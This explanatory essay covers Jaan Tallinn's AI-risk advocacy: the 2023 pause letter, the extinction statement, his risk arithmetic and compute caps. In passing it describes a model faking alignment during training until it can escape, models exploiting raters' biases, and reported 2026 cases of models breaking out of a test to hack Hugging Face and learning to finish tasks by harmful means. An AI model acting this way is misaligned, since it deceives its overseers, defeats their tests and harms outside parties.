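# Jaan Tallinn's 2023 public advocacy on AI risk: the pause letter, the extinction statement and the UN advisory body

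## Who is Jaan Tallinn, and why did he back a six-month pause in AI training?

Jaan Tallinn, born in Soviet Estonia in 1972, is a programmer and investor who led much of the engineering behind the file-sharing service Kazaa and then the internet calling service Skype. Since 2009 he has devoted much of his time and money to one concern, that AI systems will become more capable than people and that people will lose control of them, perhaps fatally. In March 2023 he helped launch an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war as an extinction risk. He also asked governments that year to cap the computing power used for any one model, and in October he joined the UN Secretary-General's new advisory body on AI.

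Tallinn became interested in AI risk towards the end of his time at Skype, when he found the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who had long argued that a machine smarter than people would probably wipe out humanity. Tallinn recalled on the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that there were about a thousand essays, scattered through a shared blog, and that he wrote his own software to put them in order. He sent Yudkowsky a cold email, met him in 2009, and tried to find flaws in the argument but found none.

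Tallinn gave some money, but he thinks it mattered more that he began repeating the arguments to people who would rather hear them from a founder of Skype. *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, the write-up of an interview he gave after the letter appeared, describes two institutes that came out of those conversations. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded in Cambridge, England, in 2012, is academic and covers many dangers, including climate change. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2014, moves faster and concentrates on nuclear weapons and AI. Tallinn also invested in the companies he worried about. He was an early investor in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round and backed the smaller lab Conjecture. He says he did this to have a voice in the companies, not to make money, though his fortune, including the Anthropic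 stake, is now an estimated €10.3 billion, according to Деловые ведомости's *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026).

### "Summon and tame"

Tallinn was persuaded by an argument with few technical premises. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees because humans are more capable. AI will probably become more capable than humans, and it will then decide what happens to humans. In Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an interview of 13 April 2023 and his fullest account of the letter, he added that such a system need not be conscious, only competent. He most feared the point at which AI systems become better than human researchers at developing AI, because the most capable systems on the planet would then be developed without human help.

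His reasons for wanting a pause in 2023 in particular relate to how developers make language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large dataset. This stage usually costs the most because it uses the most compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Later stages turn the result into a usable assistant. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, and in spring 2023 Tallinn put three developers in the first tier: OpenAI, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, and Anthropic.

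Tallinn thought that as AI developed, people steadily lost their understanding of how it worked. In the 1980s, engineers interviewed experts and wrote their rules into programs by hand, so anyone could see how a program reached its answer. Later, in supervised learning, people labelled examples and the machine found the pattern. In pretraining, developers supply an enormous amount of unlabelled text, and the model picks up whatever skills help it predict the next word.

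Tallinn calls this "summon and tame". A company spends hundreds of millions of dollars to summon a mind it cannot control, examines it, and then tries to tame it. The taming is largely reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rate highly. He thought this worked on weak minds but might not work for very long.

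The metaphor rests on a claim about selection. Training selects models by their behaviour, and many different sets of motives could produce the same behaviour. Evolution similarly selected humans for reproduction without giving them any understanding of what it was selecting for. Tallinn was most scared by the possibility of a model that realises it is in training and pretends to have the goal its trainers want until it can escape. If that is possible, good behaviour at the taming stage is weak evidence of what the model will do later, and it is safer to stop before the summoning.

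### What the letter asked for

The pause letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were to be strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

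The signatories said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and they wanted researchers to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023), the Future of Life Institute added that systems already on the market could stay in use and that the call concerned a very small pool of companies. The letter also listed measures for policymakers: new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, watermarks on synthetic content, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

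The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". When people pointed this out, FLI replied that the total compute in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power. It said a pause could apply above some threshold but did not propose a number.

### How the letter came about, and why six months

Tallinn signed the letter and was there when it started. He told Cognitive Revolution that on 21 March he was on a catch-up call with FLI colleagues. They had noticed worried articles by the columnist Ezra Klein and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and had been hearing the same worries in private, including from people inside the labs. Common knowledge, in the game theorist's sense, seemed to be missing. Many people were alarmed, but none could be sure that others were, or that the others knew it too. A public list of names would fix that, and FLI had run open letters before, so they decided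 to draft one.

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. Tallinn described the arguments over the drafts as an insider, and in 2026 he still said that "we" at FLI had initiated the letter. Neither he nor FLI attributes particular wording to him.

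They worked fast. The letter is dated the day after the call, and Tallinn conceded that several more weeks would have made it much better. The haste caused problems when somebody posted the embargoed text on social media and people added false names to the list of signatories before FLI had a proper way of checking them.

Tallinn also backed the pause because, he said, lab leaders had been saying sensible things about the need to coordinate and slow down but never said when. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of compute. The signatories quoted that passage and replied that the point was now.

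The six-month figure appeared in some drafts of the letter and not in others. It finally stayed in because of what a refusal would show. If FLI asked for an indefinite halt and the labs refused, onlookers would be unsurprised and would still assume that the labs could pause for six months if they had to. They could no longer assume this if the labs refused a six-month pause. So if the request was going to fail, Tallinn preferred that it be a modest one. If it succeeded, the main benefit would be confidence that a pause is possible at all.

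By April 2026 he was putting this more sharply, saying on Manifold that FLI had set the six-month limit partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. That account is neater than what he said in April 2023, when he thought the letter might still bring about a real pause, with double-digit uncertainty both ways. His earlier view suggests he did not see the letter as a request designed to be turned down. The inference also has a gap, because a refusal by the labs is evidence that they will not stop on their own, but it is little evidence of whether governments could make them stop.

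Tallinn acknowledged on the *London Futurists Podcast* that he wanted a longer pause, perhaps an indefinite one, and that six months would probably not be enough to make language models provably safe. The letter's "at least" wording allows for a longer pause, and he was open about wanting one when asked, but some signatories may have thought they were endorsing a short break.

### What the time was for

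When pressed on what six months could achieve, Tallinn made fairly modest claims. He said some of the benefit would come by itself, because society would know more about GPT-4 after living with it for six months. Researchers could also work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. He cited the researcher Neel Nanda's list of 200 open problems in the field, many of which could be studied without the newest models.

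He was also interested in evaluations, then a young project at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, where Paul Christiano's group was testing what models could do in principle. Tallinn wanted to build such tests into training. As far as he knew, labs started a run without knowing what it would produce and inspected the result afterwards. He wondered whether they could instead test the model at every step and get some guarantee about what was emerging. He thought a pause might push companies to do this, because it would signal that society found the current method too reckless, but he predicted only that things would be in "a better place" after six months.

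Anthropic's approach to safety is a counterargument to a pause that Tallinn took seriously. The company holds that some abilities appear only in the largest models, so safety researchers need frontier models to study, and someone has to train them. He called this a genuine dilemma. The newest models often do allow more useful work, but by his estimate each new generation also carried a 1 to 50 per cent risk of killing everyone. He did not think anyone had worked out how to weigh that benefit against the risk. He preferred Conjecture's approach of combining weaker models into structures that people can follow.

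### The objections

The most common objection to the letter was that China would not pause. Tallinn replied that China did not seem to be racing, or at least not as hard as the American labs were racing each other. He said its government had shown little tolerance for technology it could not control, and half-joked that a Chinese executive who released an erratic chatbot might disappear. He also argued that six months was too short for China to catch up with the United States, and that nobody would win by being first to build an AI that could not be controlled. He called it a suicide race, and said that even if a mass murderer were on the loose and your family were certain to die, you would not kill your family yourself.

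Not all of these answers support the indefinite halt Tallinn hoped for. The argument that a pause would be "too short to catch up" is a good defence only of a short one, such as six months. For a longer pause, he relied on international agreements over compute, modelled on nuclear arms control, which he expected to become increasingly important from about two years out. He also accepted that military action might one day be necessary against a state or organisation that insisted on building the wrong kind of AI. In 2026 he was still arguing that coordination with China was possible. He noted that Chinese officials said they were open to it, but admitted he could not tell what lay behind their statements.

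A second objection, which I think mostly stands, was that the pause had no end condition. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the Cognitive Revolution interview, asked twice what would make Tallinn comfortable with training the next generation. Tallinn said that the acceptable risk was not zero, since a comet could hit the planet during the call. He pointed to evaluations as a route to more responsible training, but gave no test that a lab could pass. The letter lists protocols and institutions, but FLI conceded in its FAQs that these would take longer than six months, and nobody had translated the courtroom standard "beyond a reasonable doubt" into a measurement.

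Critics also charged FLI with feeding hype and distracting from harms AI was already causing. To the charge of hype, FLI answered that no natural law rules out machines that match people at almost any task, and that such machines would have profound consequences. FLI acknowledged that it might be wrong, and Tallinn acknowledged that the danger he saw ahead might not be real. The charge of hype looks weaker now than it did then. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported slowing its own training, partly because an unreleased model might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattack skills.

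FLI listed discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power as present harms that also needed work, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. Tallinn was blunter in 2026, arguing that campaigners should say what they are actually worried about and should not expect fixing related problems to remove the risk of extinction.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, argued in *Time* that the letter asked for too little. Tallinn presumably shared his goal, since he wanted a longer pause himself, but they differed on tactics. Tallinn's argument about failure is in effect his reply to Yudkowsky, because it implies that the public would have learned less if the letter had asked for everything and been refused.

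### What happened next

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two days later, Akhil (2023) claimed over 30,000 in FLI's newsletter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*. FLI's copy of the letter from 5 May gives 27,565. FLI does not explain the drop, though its trouble with false names is a plausible cause. The response astonished Tallinn, who remembered earlier FLI letters drawing a thousand names or fewer.

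The leading AI companies said little publicly about the letter. Tallinn recalled reading, though he wasn't sure where, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appreciated its spirit but had reservations. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, welcomed the discussion on a *New York Times* podcast and thought governments would have to be involved. DeepMind and Anthropic had made no statement by mid-April, although three DeepMind research scientists were among the prominent signatories, as were the heads of Stability AI and Conjecture. Tallinn reported that most lab leaders were somewhat sympathetic in private.

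Politicians responded faster. In *Don't Look Up!*, another FLI newsletter, Jones (2023) credited the letter with spurring twelve European lawmakers to call for rules on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4) and for a global summit on AI. Members of a US Senate subcommittee discussed the letter at a hearing. FLI is not the best judge of its own campaign's influence, but the lawmakers' call and the hearing were public events.

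No six-month pause followed. Tallinn said in April 2026 that companies were in a trap, because any company that slows down alone drops out of the race while the others continue.

Four months later, OpenAI did slow down alone. After its models broke out of an internal test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The New York Times' *OpenAI's Two-Week Pause* (2026) called this the first known case of a major lab voluntarily slowing down. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime. Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents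 of its own, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without falling out of the race, which is more than Tallinn's trap would suggest. They still fall far short of the pause proposed in the letter, because each company chose its own timing and length, and neither pause bound anyone else. They also complicate "summon and tame", because both companies traced the misbehaviour partly to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the "summoning" stage. Reinforcement learning had rewarded models for completing tasks, and some had learned to do so by harmful means. This largely fits Tallinn's point about selecting for behaviour and not for motives, but it fits less well with his focus on pretraining.

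By then, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. This is close to what the 2023 signatories had requested. Tallinn has continued to seek more than a short pause. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) reported that in December 2026 he was calling for a moratorium on frontier model development.

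## How likely did he think human extinction was, and what did the May 2023 statement add?

In April 2023, Tallinn told Cognitive Revolution that every tenfold increase in the compute used to train a model carried a 1 to 50% chance of a "life ending disaster". Less than seven weeks later, he was among the hundreds of scientists and executives who signed a statement that treated extinction as a serious risk but did not estimate its probability.

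### The argument for extinction

Tallinn based his case on a comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more capable species. He expected AI to take control without joining human society. He rejected the more comforting story, which he thought was especially common in Asia, that AI will become conscious as it gets smarter and then join society like any other group of people.

The comparison leaves out that people build AI and can try to give it their own goals, whereas chimpanzees did not build humans. Tallinn's answer is that training selects models by their behaviour, so developers do not know which motives the models have. Labenz, his interviewer, added that the people judging the behaviour are unreliable too. Testers preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor only about 70% of the time, and a capable model might learn to exploit their biases. When Labenz asked whether he saw a promising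 way round this, Tallinn said no, though he called it an open research question.

His greatest fear was AI that outdoes human researchers at developing AI, because anyone who delegates a decision gives up some control over the outcome, and people were already rushing to delegate AI development. He did not count Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", in which one AI system helps to constrain another, as an example of this, because there the AI is not developing the next generation. He thought it lucky that the language models of 2023 were slow, and so expensive to train that only a few organisations could do it. Systems designed by AI might not be language models, and so might not have those limits.

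Of the steps in his argument, Tallinn gave the least support to the one from humans losing control to everyone dying. Chimpanzees, for example, lost control of their future and still exist. Tallinn pictured an AI that takes the solar system apart down to the atoms and rebuilds it, which would leave no room for people. But this requires a system that is both extremely capable and indifferent to human survival, and an AI whose motives are unknown may not be indifferent. He allowed that he could be wrong about the timing. He said the shape of a cliff was starting to appear through fog and might still be a mirage, but he thought it more likely than not that the current approach would lead there.

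### Does his arithmetic work?

Tallinn said in April 2023 that tenfold increases in compute were arriving every 6 to 18 months. He reduced his range of 1% to 50% to a single figure by taking the geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together, which gives √(0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.07, or 7%. This is a reasonable choice when the top of a range is fifty times the bottom, because the ordinary average, 25.5%, barely reflects the low end. He then guessed that developers could make five or six more increases before running short of compute, and concluded that by then "we are more likely dead than not".

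That conclusion does not follow from 7%. If each step carries a risk p, the chance of disaster within n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 7% per step, this is 30% after five steps and 35% after six, and it first exceeds 50% at the tenth. Even adding the risks together, which overstates the total, gives 42% after six steps. For disaster to be more likely than not within five or six steps, the risk per step would have to be about 11 to 13%.

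His full range supports his view better than his single figure does. If the true risk is equally likely to be a constant 1% or a constant 50% per step, the chance of disaster over five steps is 5% in the first case and 97% in the second, or about 51% on average. A less extreme assumption spreads belief evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, with 7% at the midpoint.

| Assumed risk per tenfold increase | After 1 | After 5 | After 6 | After 10 |
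|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 1% | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| Constant 7% | 7% | 30% | 35% | 52% |
| Constant 50% | 50% | 97% | 98% | over 99% |
| Equal weight on 1% and 50% | 26% | 51% | 52% | 55% |
| Even spread from 1% to 50%, logarithmic scale | 13% | 40% | 43% | 55% |

These are illustrations, and Tallinn did not say how he weighted his range. They show that "more likely dead than not" depends on giving substantial weight to the top of it. I suspect he did, because earlier in the same interview he sounded much bleaker than 30 or 35%. He said that if the world could not constrain large training runs "we're just going to die", and called this a fairly confident prediction.

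All the inputs are judgements, because there is no data on how often training runs end civilisations. Tallinn also said in 2023 that he had yet to meet anyone at an AI lab who put the risk from the next generation of models below 1%, but the people who discuss extinction with him are not a random sample. He himself described Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as completely dismissing the risks.

Labenz asked whether humanity had just survived a 7% risk with GPT-4. Tallinn admitted that hindsight made him want to say no, but he thought an estimate below 1% would have been unreasonable given what he knew beforehand. The years since provide a little more evidence. At his pace, there would have been two to seven tenfold increases between GPT-4's release and December 2026. If each had carried a 50% risk, humanity's chance of surviving would have been 25% for two increases and under 1% for seven. At 7%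 each, the chances would have been 86% and 60%. Survival so far is therefore evidence against the top of his range, which his conclusion depends on, but is only weak evidence about the middle.

He could fairly reply that the risk is not constant. His argument implies that it rises with capability, so earlier models may have been the safe ones. In December 2026 he was still warning of extinction within five years unless people kept AI under control, according to The News International's *Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity* (2026).

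### One sentence, 350 names

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories endorsed a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The pause letter had called for particular companies to stop a particular activity for at least six months, while the extinction statement made no specific request. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that Hendrycks thought a longer text could bury the main message and that people might object to small details. Hendrycks hoped that policies would come later.

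The short statement attracted people who had not signed the pause letter in March. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, although OpenAI's Sam Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, but not the third, LeCun. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. It also listed professors from Chinese universities and experts on pandemics, climate and nuclear technology among the signatories.

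For Tallinn, the extinction statement solved half of a problem. A month earlier, in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he had complained that lab leaders worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the worry. Now they had expressed the worry publicly but still taken no step to address it. At Anthropic, for example, co-founder Jack Clark had told Semafor that the company did not sign the pause letter because its policy is not to sign petitions. Yet Dario and Daniela Amodei and four other co-founders signed the extinction statement under their own names. A policy about company signatures explains some of that difference, but it presumably helped that the statement did not require Anthropic to do anything.

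The statement only weakly supports Tallinn's estimate. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand could sign it, since even that risk would justify making prevention a global priority. The signatories may also have had different dangers in mind. Shortly before publishing the statement, CAIS summarised Bengio's thinking on how AI might threaten humanity. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that Bengio's main concern was a malicious person giving an AI harmful instructions. Tallinn was mostly worried about the labs losing control of their own models.

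It is also unclear whether Tallinn was already on the board of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which issued the statement, when he signed it. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a biography on a Singapore government conference site, places him on the board by 4 December 2023. An archived copy of the signatory list from 31 May, Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), describes him only as "Co-Founder of Skype". This does not settle the matter, because the list also omits his role at FLI, although it does give a board seat for at least one other signatory, Adam D'Angelo of OpenAI. If Tallinn had already joined the CAIS board in May, the list should have included that role.

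### Was the warning a form of marketing?

Many critics thought the statement served the companies whose leaders had signed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) quoted the columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for an executive like Altman, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated that it might be linked to the executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies, including Facebook, had previously asked for regulation and then gained a say when lawmakers wrote the rules.

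There was some evidence for this. DW reported that Altman had been calling for regulation but threatened to leave Europe when the EU proposed rules, then partly retreated. Meyer similarly argued that the statement played up the technology's power without limiting what the companies could do next.

In judging whether the claim is true, the signers' motives matter more than usual because the statement contains no argument, so its force depends on how far we trust them. I would give little weight to the executives' signatures and more to those of people with less to gain commercially. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed despite the risk of drawing attention away from climate change. He had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped that it might deal with one of these problems in time. Bengio and Tallinn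 had also signed the pause letter, whose request would have cost the leading labs money.

Even the pause letter involved commercial interests. It applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so labs below that level would have had six months to catch up with OpenAI. After its publication, reports emerged that Elon Musk, one of its best-known signatories, was backing a ChatGPT competitor.

The suspicion that CAIS exists to help incumbents looks weaker now that a statement linked to it has criticised Anthropic shortly before the company's stock market flotation. Nobel and Turing prizewinners signed the "MisAnthropic Statement" in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories also included Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development.

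Other critics thought the warning drew attention away from harm already happening. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. An opinion piece in Undark predicted that efforts to reduce extinction risk would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. The statement mentions no present harms, though CAIS had said they needed attention too.

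Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why anyone would keep improving a technology they feared so much. She pointed out that AI is not a tsunami, and that if it causes existential worry, perhaps developers should put the brakes on. Her objection is a serious problem for Altman. Tallinn could agree with it, since he had been calling for a pause since March, but he also had to explain why he had helped fund AI development.

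### Tallinn's own stake

By April 2023 Tallinn had invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, according to Semafor. He had sat on DeepMind's board and led Anthropic's $124 million funding round. He was also an observer on Anthropic's board, a role that typically lets an investor attend meetings but not vote.

He defended his investments by saying he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". He told Cognitive Revolution that he tried to hold enough of a company to have a voice but not so much that he sped it up. Because he was investing his own money, he could support founders who wanted to walk away from a profitable but troubling contract, which a fund manager with clients would find harder. At Anthropic he argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted, instead of taking one himself.

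The displacement argument works only if somebody else would have supplied the money. In that case, Tallinn gained some influence and added little speed; otherwise, he helped to create another competitor. This is hardest to know when an investor leads a new company's first large round, as Tallinn did, and he was uneasy about it at the time. He told Semafor that it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but "this is proliferation".

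His influence had achieved little. In April 2023 Labenz asked him about a leaked document in which Anthropic reportedly planned to raise about $5 billion and warned that companies falling behind in 2025 and 2026 might never catch up. Tallinn would not confirm it because of his position at the company, but said that if it was accurate, it was strong evidence of a race "that is going to get us killed". Two weeks later he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". Albergotti (2023), who interviewed him, described this as admitting defeat, but Tallinn had given up only on steering the labs through investment. He now wanted governments to cap training compute.

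The failed strategy made him extremely rich. Деловые ведомости reported a fortune of €10.3 billion in 2026, and Forbes estimated more than $20 billion that November, after Anthropic went public. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) credits Anthropic with making him a billionaire. Both estimates cover everything he owns, so they give only an upper limit on the value of his Anthropic shares.

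Tallinn plainly profits from what he warns against, but it is harder to argue that he warns in order to profit. A long halt to frontier training would probably wipe out much of Anthropic's value, and he was still demanding one in December 2026, when he had far more to lose than in 2023. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, quotes him saying that the process "needs to stop". His praise of Anthropic is more awkward evidence. In 2023 he called it far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and a warning that AI may kill everyone is good publicity for a company with a reputation for being careful. But he added that he was not sure anyone, including Anthropic, should be building such systems.

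### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

Tallinn also signed a third appeal, which FLI launched on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms the date. This appeal again made a demand, which the CAIS statement had not. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. More than 70,000 people have signed. Early signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

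The prohibition goes further than either text from 2023. The extinction statement named a priority and the pause letter asked for a pause of at least six months, but the prohibition has no time limit. It also says what would end it, which the pause letter did not do clearly. The conditions are still loose, because nobody has specified how broad a consensus or how strong a public mandate would be enough. Stuart Russell, who signed, denied that it was a ban in the usual sense and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

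In another respect it would restrict less than the pause letter. FLI's press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under either definition, a company could keep training larger models as long as they fell short of superintelligence. By Tallinn's own argument this would be dangerous, because he believed that every tenfold increase carried a risk and that developers did not know what a training run would produce until they had finished it.

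## How did he want governments to limit computing power, and would such limits work?

By late April 2023 Tallinn was asking governments to cap the compute that anyone may use to train a new model, which he told Semafor was the best thing they could do. He did not give a figure. In the longer run he wanted countries to agree on limits, as they have with nuclear weapons.

A cap on computing power fits Tallinn's view that developers cannot know what a training run will produce until it has finished. A rule about finished models would come too late, whereas officials can estimate a run's compute before it begins. A cap would also not restrict existing models. Tallinn told Cognitive Revolution that models of GPT-4's generation would keep improving without new large runs and could be "super disruptive", and that he would not want to be an art student in 2023. But he treated this as an economic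 problem, not a threat to human survival.

FLI's staff had set out a more detailed programme earlier that month in a policy brief, "Policymaking in the Pause". They wanted governments to require a risk assessment before granting access to large amounts of specialised computing power, to monitor data centres, and to regulate AI chips so that the chips could alert officials to unauthorised training runs. They also asked for outside audits, national AI agencies, legal liability, safeguards against leaked models, money for safety research and standards for AI-generated content. The compute proposal is closer to a licence than a cap, because a company with a good enough risk assessment could train a model of any size. Tallinn described his cap without such an exception.

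### The comparison with uranium

The nuclear comparison is closest for uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon typically needs about 90%. Enriching it that far takes thousands of centrifuges, a lot of money and buildings that are hard to hide, so inspectors concentrate on enrichment plants. Pretraining a frontier model similarly takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few suppliers and run for weeks or months in large data centres. The finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it, so the best time to intervene is before it exists.

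A cap on computing power that is strict this year may be loose in three years, even if everyone obeys it, because researchers keep finding methods that need less compute to reach a given level of AI capability. Limits on uranium enrichment do not have this problem, since physics fixes how much enrichment a bomb needs.

### What a threshold means in numbers

Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Officials could also estimate training compute from the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip in 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that lower rate, 25,000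 of them would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $140 million.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take the same chips less than 12 days and cost about $14 million, or a developer could use 1,000 chips for nine or ten months. Many more organisations can manage that, so each tenfold reduction in a cap makes training harder to notice and the cap harder to enforce.

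Governments have used such numbers, but to trigger duties and not to forbid training.

| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report training plans and safety test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | These duties began in August 2025 |
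| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety information and report critical incidents, with extra duties for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar duties for large developers | The governor signed it in December 2025 |

A company can legally exceed any of these thresholds if it carries out the required duties, whereas Tallinn's cap would make it stop. If a reporting threshold is too low, companies must do paperwork for some harmless models. A cap that is too low would block useful research, and one that is too high would allow the training run that Tallinn feared.

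The US federal government has moved further from compulsory rules since 2023. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary standards, including independent audits and protections against AI gaining unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

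### Laptops, leaks and scattered chips

Reed Albergotti, who interviewed Tallinn for Semafor, doubted that any regulation could stop a dangerous AI. He suggested that people might soon need only a laptop to make killer robots, and preferred that the US government hire top researchers and lead AI development itself.

This objection conflates training a model with using one. A laptop running at ten trillion operations a second would need more than 300,000 years to perform 10²⁶, so training a frontier model on a laptop would require enormous efficiency gains. Running or modifying a finished model takes far less compute, so Albergotti's worry is valid for models that have already spread. That is also a reason to act before training, as Tallinn wanted.

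Leaks were already a problem when he spoke. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. A compute cap would limit how capable a leaked model could be, but would not help recover one. It would also do little to stop people from improving a leaked model with more training, unless officials added the new compute to the original total and could identify who was doing the training.

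Distributed training could undermine the other half of the uranium comparison, that the work happens at a small number of sites. Developers normally keep their chips close together because the chips must constantly exchange results. Researchers have found ways to make them communicate less often, and in 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated the training of a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. The method worked at that modest scale. The run used a trillion tokens and about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. A frontier run would still need a very large number of chips, wherever they were, so a government that tracked both chip sales and data centres would have a reasonable chance of noticing it.

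### Most Claude models in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP

A more serious difficulty emerged on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with much less. They included models that had advanced the frontier. He added that a 10²⁶ threshold could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believed its training was more efficient.

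Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published the same day. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

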